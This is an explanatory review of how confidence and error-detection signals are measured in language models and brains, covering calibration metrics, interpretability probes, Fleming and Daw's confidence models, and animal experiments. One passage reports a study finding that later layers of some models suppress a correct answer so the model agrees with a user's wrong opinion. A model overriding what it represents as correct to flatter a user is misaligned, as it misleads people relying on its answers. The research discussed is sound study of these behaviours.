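# Internal agreement signals in language models and what they show about machine metacognition

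## Confidence, calibration and the inside of a transformer

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating each next word, or piece of a word, through a series of layers. Researchers can interrupt the calculation at any layer to see which word the model would produce if it ended there. The model's final answer is right more often when these early guesses match it. Neuroscientists have found apparently similar signals in brains, where neural activity that accompanies a decision also predicts whether the decision was correct. This similarity doesn't show that language models have a sense of their own reliability, because a pattern inside a model can predict its failures without the model using it, just as a mechanic can hear that an engine is about to break down even though the sound plays no part in how the engine runs.

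### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Confidence here means an estimate of the probability that an answer already chosen is correct. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, makes the same distinction and keeps "certainty" for degrees of belief about anything else. Someone who glances at a tilted line may have only a rough idea of its angle, which is uncertainty about the world. Once they answer "counterclockwise", their confidence is their estimate of the chance that this answer is right.

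Research on language models has a parallel distinction. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write uncertainty as U(x), which depends on the question x alone, and confidence as C(x, s), which depends on the question and on one specific answer s. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible answers:

U(x) = −Σₛ p(s | x) log p(s | x)

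The simplest measure of confidence is the probability that the model gave to the answer it produced, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces:

C(x, s) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

The logarithm of this product is the answer's log-probability. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the capital of France to illustrate the difference between uncertainty and confidence. Uncertainty covers Paris, Lyon, Toulouse and every other plausible reply, while confidence concerns only "Paris". Both can be low at once. If a model gives Paris 95% and Lyon 3%, its uncertainty about the question is low, but programs often draw the answer at random from the distribution, and if they draw "Lyon", confidence in that answer should be low too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large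 Language Models*, point out that this combination is much more common in text generation than in ordinary classification. Lin and colleagues found that confidence was a more reliable guide than uncertainty to whether a given response was correct.

Log-probability is an imperfect measure of confidence because it belongs to a specific wording, not to the meaning. "Paris" and "It is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Another option is to ask the model how sure it is, which gives a stated confidence (papers usually call it verbal confidence). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that some papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably.

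### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence signal can be good in two ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a signal is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

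The table shows three invented signals for the same ten answers, six of them right.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | right | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | right | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 40% |
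| 9 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **ECE** | | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Signal A follows an example from Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*. Its discrimination is perfect because every right answer outranks every wrong one, but the four answers at 80% are all wrong and the calibration error is large. Signal B has no calibration error, since 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for deciding which ones to check. Anyone who knows the outcomes of a few past answers can repair signal A by relabelling its two levels, but relabelling cannot repair signal B. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue that a user needs both properties, because poor calibration leads the user to misread the score and a score with zero discrimination does not help the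 user tell right answers from wrong ones.

Signal C discriminates about as well as a real model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to researchers, to rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12. That AUROC is clearly better than guessing, but many wrong answers still got higher ratings than right ones.

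AUROC also depends on how well the subject does the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses every answer on a two-choice test. The correct answers are lucky guesses, so the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones. Two models may therefore differ in AUROC because one is better at the questions, even if they don't differ in self-assessment.

### Monitoring and control

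Metacognition is the capacity to assess and regulate one's own mental operations. Fleming describes a student revising for an exam, who judges whether they have learned the material and studies more if they have not. The judgement is monitoring, and the decision to study more is control. In a language model, monitoring might mean stating low confidence in an answer that is wrong, and control might mean declining to answer or looking the fact up. A system could be capable of monitoring but not control.

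"Metacognition" has no settled meaning in AI research. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often apply the term to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its own output, which is fairly different from what psychologists mean. The survey also covers the narrower idea of introspection, which is knowledge that originates in a system's internal states and that outside observers cannot access.

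That narrower idea matters because good confidence ratings don't require it. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, separate second-order behaviour, such as rating one's own decision, from the internal representation that produces it. A person can rate a visual judgement by how faint the picture was, without representing the judgement. A language model could do the same by giving low confidence ratings to questions on obscure subjects. Its ratings might distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but someone who saw only the questions could produce similar ratings.

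### From tokens to probabilities

The language models in these experiments are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then goes through the layers in turn. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write one step as

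hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector that arrives at layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer computes from it. The important part is the plus sign. A layer adds its result to the vector and leaves the earlier contributions in the sum. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B has about sixty layers, so its final vector is the sum of about sixty such contributions and the original token vector.

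Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. The vector at any position can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Suppose the text contains a question, an answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer. The vector at the line break, the post-answer token, can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request. If it carries an estimate of whether the answer is right, the model computed that estimate before any request for it appeared. Kumaran and colleagues based their experiments on this constraint.

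After the last layer, the program rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which produces one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,000 to over 250,000 tokens in the models Belrose and colleagues mention). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary held only Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, with scores of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 94%, 5% and 2%. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the gap of 3 between Paris and Lyon makes Paris about twenty times as likely. This answer-score gap is the nearest thing a transformer has to the balance of evidence between two options, which neuroscientists measure in brains. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network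 again for the next one.

Every layer adds to the same vector, so a researcher can apply the output matrix before the final layer to get a provisional prediction. The logit lens does this, and the tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers in its internal vectors. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits weights that separate the two groups. A probe can score well for reasons that make the result misleading, for example by memorising particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task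 that assigns random labels to words. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

The other methods change the activations and observe what happens to the output:

- Steering adds a direction to the activations. Kumaran and colleagues extracted directions that encode high or low confidence, added them at one token, and checked whether the stated confidence rose or fell.
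- Patching copies activations in from another run. In the same study, the experimenters blotted out the answer by replacing its activations with averages, then restored the original activations at a single token and layer to see how much of the original confidence came back.
- Ablation replaces activations with an average over many runs. Whatever was specific to the present answer disappears, and the experimenters look for what breaks.

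These interventions are necessary because a model may not use a property that a probe can decode. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) showed this in tiny two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, and on harder versions of the task its estimates correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the directions that carried this information did not reduce the models' accuracy on those versions, but blocking only the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the decodable directions do help to compute where attention goes, but the probe results alone would have suggested the wrong mechanism.

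In a full-sized model, the features a probe reads and the features the model uses partly overlap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false output was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The test covered one probe in a model instructed to answer deceptively, so the exact proportions may not hold for other probes or models. Kumaran and colleagues also found this problem with confidence. Probes could decode correctness at tokens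 where steering and patching had no effect.

Conversely, a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a signal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, patching some positions changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little information about the count there.

### What agrees with what

Papers use "agreement" and "consistency" for several measurements that differ greatly in what they show about metacognition. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, applies "internal consistency" to hidden layers, the choice of tokens and finished responses.

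Layer agreement measures how closely the predictions read from a model's intermediate layers match its final prediction within a single run. The model contains everything needed to compute this during the run, but it is the researcher who makes the comparison. An ordinary run applies the output matrix only once, at the end, so it produces no predictions from the middle layers. Later layers might respond to something equivalent in the residual stream, but this would need to be demonstrated.

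Sample agreement is how often separately generated answers to the same question match. Lin and colleagues generate several responses and group them by meaning, so that "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" count as one answer and "Corinth" as another. A single run does not contain the others, so the model cannot be using their agreement unless someone collects the samples and feeds them back as text. However, each run partly contains the spread of probabilities that makes samples differ.

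Another kind of signal is the agreement between a model's answer and its later evaluation of that answer, given at a later token or in reply to a follow-up question. The evaluation is the model's own output, but it is unclear what it is based on. The model may be using information left over from producing the answer, taking a fresh look at the question and answer together, or just judging how difficult the topic appears.

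All of these signals could correlate equally well with correct answers, so correlation can't show which ones the model itself uses and which are only measurements made by an outside observer. To show that the model uses a signal, experimenters must change the signal and observe a change in what the model reports or does.

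## Theory: three models of how confidence is computed

A signal that predicts whether an answer is right could be a by-product of choosing the answer or the result of a separate check. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, expressed this difference as three mathematical models of how people judge their own decisions. The models make different predictions about when someone can notice a mistake, and researchers have since applied them to language models.

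### The first-order model

All three models describe a person who decides whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The true direction is d, which is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person has only a noisy internal impression of it, the decision variable X_act. They answer "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise, and this answer is the action a (+1 or −1). A further quantity, the confidence variable X_conf, is the evidence they have when they judge how sure they are. Their confidence z is the probability that the action matches the truth:

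z = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

The models differ in how X_conf relates to X_act. In the first-order model they are the same thing:

X_act ~ N(d, σ²)

X_conf = X_act

Here N(d, σ²) is a bell curve with its centre at d and variance σ². If left and right are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(d = 1 | X_conf) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_conf / σ²))

Confidence equals this probability if the person answers "right", and one minus this probability if they answer "left". Suppose σ is 1 and X_act is −0.05, a very faint impression of leftward movement, and the person answers "left". The formula gives "right" a probability of about 0.475, so confidence in "left" is about 0.525.

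Confidence in this model can't fall below 0.5, because any impression that made the other answer more likely would also have made the person choose it. Even when they feel that they are guessing, they can't conclude that their answer was wrong.

### The post-decisional model

People do notice their own mistakes, often within moments of pressing the wrong button. The post-decisional model explains this by letting more evidence arrive after the choice:

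X_conf = X_act + X_new

X_new ~ N(d, σ²)

The extra evidence might arrive because the brain is still processing the stimulus while the finger moves. With unit noise, an impression of size x adds 2x to the log-odds of "right". The original impression of −0.05 contributes −0.1. If the new impression is +1, it contributes 2, and the total of 1.9 gives "right" a probability of 0.87. Confidence in the answer "left" drops to 0.13, and the person realises they made a mistake.

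### The second-order model

Fleming and Daw introduce their third model with two people. An actor watches the stimulus and answers. A rater watches the same stimulus, sees the actor's answer, and estimates the chance that it is right. The rater has an impression of the stimulus's movement, X_conf, but no access to the actor's impression, X_act. Both impressions have mean d, with standard deviations σ_act and σ_conf and correlation ρ. The correlation is usually positive because some of the noise is in the stimulus, which both people see.

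The rater has two clues, their own impression and the actor's answer, and combines them as follows:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) · P(a | X_conf, d)

The last term is how likely the actor was to give this answer if d were the true direction. The rater doesn't know the actor's impression, so they average over all the impressions the actor might have had:

P(a | X_conf, d) = ∫ P(a | X_act) · P(X_act | X_conf, d) dX_act

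Fleming and Daw propose that a single person does the same with their own decisions. One part of the brain may decide while another evaluates, or the evaluation may come later, when the original evidence has partly faded. Either way, the person has to infer why they acted as they did.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.6, the person has answered "left", and X_conf is +1. Given X_conf and d, X_act has mean d + 0.6(X_conf − d) and standard deviation √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

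| | If the truth is left | If the truth is right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this direction, from X_conf alone | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Expected X_act | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Probability that X_act is below zero, giving "left" | 0.401 | 0.106 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.048 | 0.093 |

Confidence in "left" is therefore 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or about 0.34. This is below 0.5, so the person detects the error. They would be more sure of the error from X_conf alone, which gives "left" only 0.12. The answer "left" is itself some evidence that the stimulus moved left, because the process that produced it is right 84% of the time.

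With these settings, someone who answered "left" concludes that they were wrong only if X_conf exceeds about 0.54. Over many trials, they would catch about 30% of their errors and wrongly suspect about 3% of their correct answers, so a second-order system can detect errors but still miss most of them.

### How the models fit together

The simpler models are special cases of the second-order model. In general, the expected value of X_act, given X_conf and d, is

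d + k(X_conf − d), where k = ρσ_act / σ_conf

If k is 1, d cancels out and the expected value is X_conf whichever way the stimulus moved, so the action adds no information about the direction beyond what X_conf provides.

When the correlation is 1 and the two noises are equal, k is 1 and X_act and X_conf are identical, which is the first-order model. For the post-decisional model, averaging the two impressions instead of adding them keeps the same information and puts X_conf on the same scale as X_act. The average has a standard deviation of σ_act/√2 and a correlation with X_act of 1/√2, so k is also 1, but X_conf can differ from X_act.

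If the person forgets some of the early evidence, or if the part of the brain that judges confidence receives only a noisy copy of it, X_conf no longer contains everything that went into the decision, so the person's own answer becomes informative again. Fleming and Daw therefore regard the simpler models as approximations that work when the confidence judgment has full access to the evidence behind the choice.

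### When low confidence means a detected error

The 0.5 limit applies only to choices between two options. With k options, a first-order system picks the most probable one, and its confidence is at least 1/k because the k probabilities add up to 1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly defines calibration for a model's top choice over confidences from 1/k to 1. If the probabilities on a four-option question were 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, a first-order system would choose the first option with a confidence of 0.30. It would correctly treat this answer as probably wrong, even though every other option is less likely to be right.

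Low confidence alone is therefore weak evidence that a system has detected an error, especially on open questions with thousands of possible answers. The evidence is stronger when the system gives one answer and then rates another as more probable.

Even this can happen in a first-order system if the program draws answers at random, as in the earlier "Lyon" example. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* by using greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token. They argue that the answer the model gave then has the highest log-probability, so a first-order signal provides no basis for rejecting it.

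The argument is fully valid only for one-token answers. Suppose a model gives "San" a probability of 0.5 and "Boston" 0.4 as the first token of an answer, then gives "Diego" 0.6 after "San". Greedy decoding produces "San Diego", with a total probability of 0.30, although "Boston" had 0.40. The answers in the experiment were typically one to three tokens long, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

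### What each model predicts

| Prediction | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence raises confidence in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person can detect their own errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing one's own action changes confidence | No | No | Yes |
| Ratings are more accurate after choosing than before | No | Only if new evidence arrives in between | Yes |
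| Confidence ratings can reflect more information than the choice did | No | Yes | Yes |

The folded X pattern in the top row can't distinguish the models because all three produce it. Error detection rules out only the first-order model. To tell the post-decisional and second-order models apart, experimenters have to test whether the action itself affects confidence.

One way to do this is to change when people give their ratings. In the worked example, X_conf was +1. Someone who rates their confidence before answering has only X_conf to go on, and would be 88% sure that "right" is correct. After answering, their confidence would be 92% if they chose "right" and 34% if they chose "left". They would choose "left" about 14% of the time, so their average confidence would be 84%. The second-order model predicts that people who rate after answering are slightly less confident on average, but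 better at telling their correct answers from their errors.

### Rating before and after choosing

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, used anagrams to test the effect of when people rate their confidence. Participants had 20 seconds to work on each scrambled Polish word, then saw a possible solution for about a third of a second and decided whether it was correct. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". One group gave the rating after answering, another after seeing the possible solution but before answering, and a third before seeing the possible solution. The researchers analyzed data from 86 people, after excluding those who scored below 60% and one who always gave the same rating.

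| When the group gave its ratings | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 4) | Odds of being right, for each step up in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After answering | 73% | 2.83 | × 1.9 |
| After seeing the word, before answering | 71% | 2.93 | × 1.5 |
| Before seeing the word | 74% | 2.20 | × 1.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the top two rows, because both groups had seen the proposed solution. Ratings tracked accuracy more closely in the group that had already answered, as the second-order model predicts, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test). Average confidence was also lower in that group, although the difference was not statistically significant. Fleming and Daw learned of these data after running their simulations, so they did not build the model to fit the data.

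The result doesn't exclude the post-decisional model. People who rated after answering also had more time to think about the word, and Siedlecka and colleagues had predicted the result, reasoning that people continue to process a problem after responding.

Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, tried to reduce this advantage. They asked people whether a cloud of moving dots was mostly red or mostly green, and added a one-second blank after the dots so that everyone had time to finish processing them. In the first experiment, with 15 people, confidence ratings given after answering distinguished right from wrong answers better, relative to task performance, than ratings given before people knew which key stood for which colour. The difference between ratings given just before and just after the key press was not significant.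 In a second experiment, with 19 people, that difference was small but significant, and average confidence was slightly lower after answering. The pooled data were about 19 times more likely if rating after the action helps than if it makes no difference.

Timing may also matter because of mental effort. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) had people judge which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast. Most of those who answered first and rated their confidence afterwards came close to calculating the true probability of being correct. Among those who gave the answer and the rating in a single response, about half seemed to use a cruder rule based only on the strength of the signal in the display they chose. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that doing both at once was harder. If so, people may rate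 their confidence better after answering simply because they are doing one thing at a time.

An experiment that Fleming and Daw describe avoids most of these problems because it altered the action signal directly. Researchers applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made difficult visual judgements. Pulses that conflicted with the person's response lowered confidence in correct answers, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, but accuracy stayed the same. This is the best evidence discussed here for the second-order model, though Fleming and Daw call the pattern only "potentially consistent" with it.

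### When metacognition is better than performance

Because AUROC also depends on how well a person does the task, psychologists often use meta-d′, which builds on d′, the standard measure of task performance. In a two-choice task, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves in units of noise. With centres at −1 and +1 and unit noise, d′ is 2, which corresponds to 84% correct answers.

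Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's do. If someone has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, which means that they did not use some of the information behind their choices when rating their confidence. A ratio of 1 means that they used all of it.

In a first-order system, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ can't exceed 1, because the rating and the choice use the same evidence. The other two models allow higher values. When Fleming and Daw simulated a second-order system with a correlation of 0.5, meta-d′ regularly exceeded d′ if X_conf was less noisy than X_act. These systems also detected more of their errors. Ratios above 1 are common in the human data that Fleming and Daw pooled from earlier studies, but Maniscalco and Lau, who devised the measure,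 suggested that such values could be artefacts, for example of errors in estimating meta-d′.

In the simulations, strengthening the correlation between X_act and X_conf without changing the noise also made metacognition worse. A rater whose evidence closely matches the actor's will tend to repeat the actor's mistakes instead of catching them. The stochastic detection and retrieval model, an older theory of confidence in memory, predicts the opposite, so experiments could in principle distinguish the two models.

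Calibration depends on the person's beliefs about how noisy their evidence is. Fleming and Daw kept the actual noise and correlation fixed and changed only what the simulated person believed about them. This produced a range of overconfidence and underconfidence.

Meta-d′ assumes that evidence follows a bell curve, and it is hard to apply to open questions, which don't have two fixed options. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) proposes instead measuring how much information the confidence ratings carry about whether each answer is correct, without inferring a hypothetical d′.

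### What could play these roles in a language model

When a language model chooses between two options, the closest counterpart of X_act is the answer-score gap, whose sign determines the choice. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this gap is a read-out of a hidden decision variable. For written answers, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* instead uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

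In people, the noise can come from having different impressions of the same stimulus on different occasions. A transformer calculates the same scores every time it receives the same input, so *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* gets comparable variation by using many images that are equally difficult but differ in irrelevant details, such as where the shapes are.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* proposes the activations at the post-answer token as X_conf. Kumaran and colleagues had already found that these activations influence stated confidence. The paper compares the two variables to recall and recognition. Someone who can't remember a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Similarly, a model's answer comes from retrieving a fact, while activations after the answer can reflect how well the question and the complete answer fit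 together.

Transformers are quite well suited to second-order confidence because the model always receives its own action, the chosen token, but not the output scores behind it. Later tokens can use attention to read the vectors that led to the answer, but each layer reads only the versions from its own depth, which were computed before the final scores. A later token therefore has the action and partial access to the evidence behind it, roughly as Fleming and Daw's rater does.

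A second-order structure still has to be demonstrated, and papers on language models tend to compare it only with the first-order model. If a language model's stated confidence predicts errors better than its log-probabilities do, that is evidence against a simple first-order account, but the post-decisional model could also explain it. The layers that process the tokens after the answer may retrieve further knowledge about the question, which could serve as X_new without any new external input.

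Separating the two explanations would require testing whether the action itself affects confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) has a suitable design. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with its original answer either visible or hidden, and the researchers measure its confidence in the original choice both times. A difference between the two conditions would show that seeing the answer affects confidence. This could be because the model treats the answer as evidence, as a rational rater would, or because training taught it to stand by earlier statements.

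### Where layer agreement belongs

Layer agreement is harder to classify. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) measures it with the logit lens, so the layers' predictions come from the same calculation that produces the final answer, before the choice and without a separate evaluation. This suggests that layer agreement is a first-order signal, with the decision variable measured at several stages instead of only at the end.

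But predictions from earlier layers sometimes favour an answer the model doesn't choose, which a purely first-order signal can't do. Suppose a model chooses Paris over Lyon on two different questions, both times with a final gap of 3. On one question the gap grows steadily from 0 to 3. On the other it falls to −2 halfway through, putting Lyon ahead, before later layers add 5. If these are the only two options, the model gives Paris a probability of 95% both times, so first-order confidence is identical. Layer agreement is lower on the second question because it depends on how the gap developed as well as its final value.

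Such reversals occur in real models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined prompts in which a user states a right or wrong opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the signal for the correct answer peaked 73% of the way through the layers and then weakened. The paper interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer so that the model agrees with the user. Mistral-7B showed a similar decline after 94% of its layers. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the signal grew through the final layer, so the reversal doesn't occur in every model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens to locate where later layers suppress the correct answer when models count characters.

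Disagreement between layers may also mean very little. Early layers often produce predictions unrelated to the question because the calculation is unfinished. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* found that intermediate predictions often lean towards particular answers whatever the question, and corrects for this before counting how many layers agree. An early prediction of "Lyon" could therefore reflect a bias in the read-out rather than evidence for Lyon.

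In Fleming and Daw's terms, layer agreement is best seen as a possible X_conf that comes from the decision process itself and is closely related, but not identical, to X_act. A researcher who combines it with the final answer to estimate whether the answer is right is making a second-order inference, with the researcher as the rater and the model as the actor. The model would be its own rater only if a later part of its computation used the earlier state to evaluate the answer.

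Comparing answers with the same final gap can show whether agreement adds anything to the decision variable. If answers with high agreement are no more accurate than the rest, agreement is just another measure of first-order confidence. If they are more accurate, agreement contains information that is no longer in the final scores.

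## Recordings and psychophysical tests: confidence signals in brains and in answer scores

Neuroscientists look for a confidence signal in a brain by recording neurons while an animal makes decisions and checking whether the activity predicts which decisions are right. But animals make fewer mistakes on easy trials, so a neuron that only responds to how clear the stimulus is will also predict accuracy. Researchers therefore compare trials of equal difficulty, give the animal a way to act on its confidence, or silence the neurons to see what changes.

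### Rats that wait for a reward

Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and indicate which was stronger. The choice was harder when the mixture was closer to equal parts. According to Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate confidence to make decisions* (2008), neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which humans also have, fired much more vigorously on hard trials than on easy ones. This activity came after the choice, and Mainen interpreted it as a signal of how uncertain the rat was that it would get a reward. In a second version of the task, the researchers lengthened the wait for the reward and let the rats abandon a trial and start another. The rats mostly abandoned the uncertain trials. This shows that rats act on something like confidence, but it doesn't show that they use the signal from these neurons to do so.

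Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, tested that link by silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. The rats chose between a left and a right port and then had to keep their snouts in the chosen one. Water arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds if the choice was correct. After an incorrect choice no water came, and the rat eventually left. The researchers also withheld the water on 10% to 15% of correct trials to measure how long a rat would wait after a correct choice.

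Waiting time is a sensible measure of confidence because each second without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong. A rat should leave when the reward it can still expect from waiting drops below what it could earn by starting again. Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time:

wait = τ · ln[ C/(1 − C) · (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

Here C is the rat's confidence, τ is the typical delay before a correct choice is rewarded (1.5 seconds in the experiment), and κ is the average rate of reward from moving on. If κτ were 0.2, a rat with 60% confidence should wait about 2.7 seconds, and one with 90% confidence about 5.4 seconds. The ten rats behaved much as the formula predicts. Their accuracy rose from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest, and it was higher on longer waits even when the odour mixture was the same.

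The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. The rats identified odours as accurately as before and waited about as long on average, but their waiting times predicted less reliably whether they were right, because they left earlier after correct choices and stayed longer after wrong ones. General impatience or a loss of interest in water would have shortened both kinds of wait.

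Four rats is a small sample. The researchers had excluded five others because the injection tubes were in the wrong place, but these rats provide a useful comparison. In three of them, the tubes lay too far to the side, and the drug had no effect on choices or waiting. In the other two, the tubes also reached an area that processes smell, and accuracy fell. The results suggest that rats use the orbitofrontal cortex to act on their confidence but not to make the choice. They don't show where the brain computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think it likely that other regions compute choice and confidence together and pass the result on.

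### Monkeys with a safe option

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision*, found a confidence signal in the neurons that form the decision. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and indicated its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared after the dots vanished. Choosing it always earned a drink, but one about 80% as large. The monkeys couldn't predict which trials would offer this safe option, so they had to judge the direction every time.

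The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered. A monkey that responded only to difficulty would not have shown this improvement, because the trials in each comparison were equally hard. The improvement also appeared when the researchers repeated exactly the same dot patterns, so the monkeys must have been responding partly to variation in their own brains.

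Kiani and Shadlen recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a parietal region whose activity predicts upcoming eye movements. According to the review *Metacognition in human decision-making*, these neurons fire faster as a monkey gathers evidence for the target they respond to, and more slowly when it chooses the other target. Many researchers therefore treat their firing rate as the decision variable. On trials where the monkey would later take the safe option, firing settled at an intermediate level before that option appeared.

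Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the intermediate average was not a blend of trials with high firing and trials with low firing, because firing rates varied too little from trial to trial. They also subtracted the average response to each strength and direction of motion. The remaining fluctuations still predicted when a monkey would take the safe option, so difficulty alone can't explain the link between firing rates and that choice.

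In Kiani and Shadlen's model, confidence depends on both the evidence and the time spent gathering it, since the same total is less convincing if it took longer to reach. They fitted three parameters to how often the monkeys chose the safe option and to their accuracy on trials without it. The model then predicted accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the safe option, with an R² of 0.95. They concluded that this behaviour does not require a metacognitive explanation. Their account fits the first-order model well, because the choice and the confidence both come from one quantity.

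Researchers have raised two objections to treating the recordings as a pure measure of confidence. Fleming and colleagues point out that when the same activity determines the choice, researchers may confuse confidence with how strongly the animal favours one option over the other. Lak and colleagues object to the safe option, because an animal may take it when it is inattentive or unmotivated, and because no trial yields both a choice and a confidence report. They raise the same problem about an experiment on the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain. Silencing it with a drug made monkeys take a safe option more often without affecting how they classified the stimuli, but the drug might only have made them more cautious.

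In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) later removed the safe option and let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. They found that shortly before a monkey reported its choice, its parietal neurons still carried information about whether that choice was right. They calculated that this information would be enough to produce the patterns of confidence researchers see in people. As in the earlier study, the recordings alone don't show that the monkey relies on this signal.

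Artificial networks can develop a similar arrangement. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a neural network trained on perceptual decisions, in one version with a safe option like the monkeys'. The network learned to represent both choice and confidence with a single decision variable, without being designed to. It resembles parietal neurons in this respect, so the arrangement is not specific to brains, and finding it in a language model would not be especially surprising.

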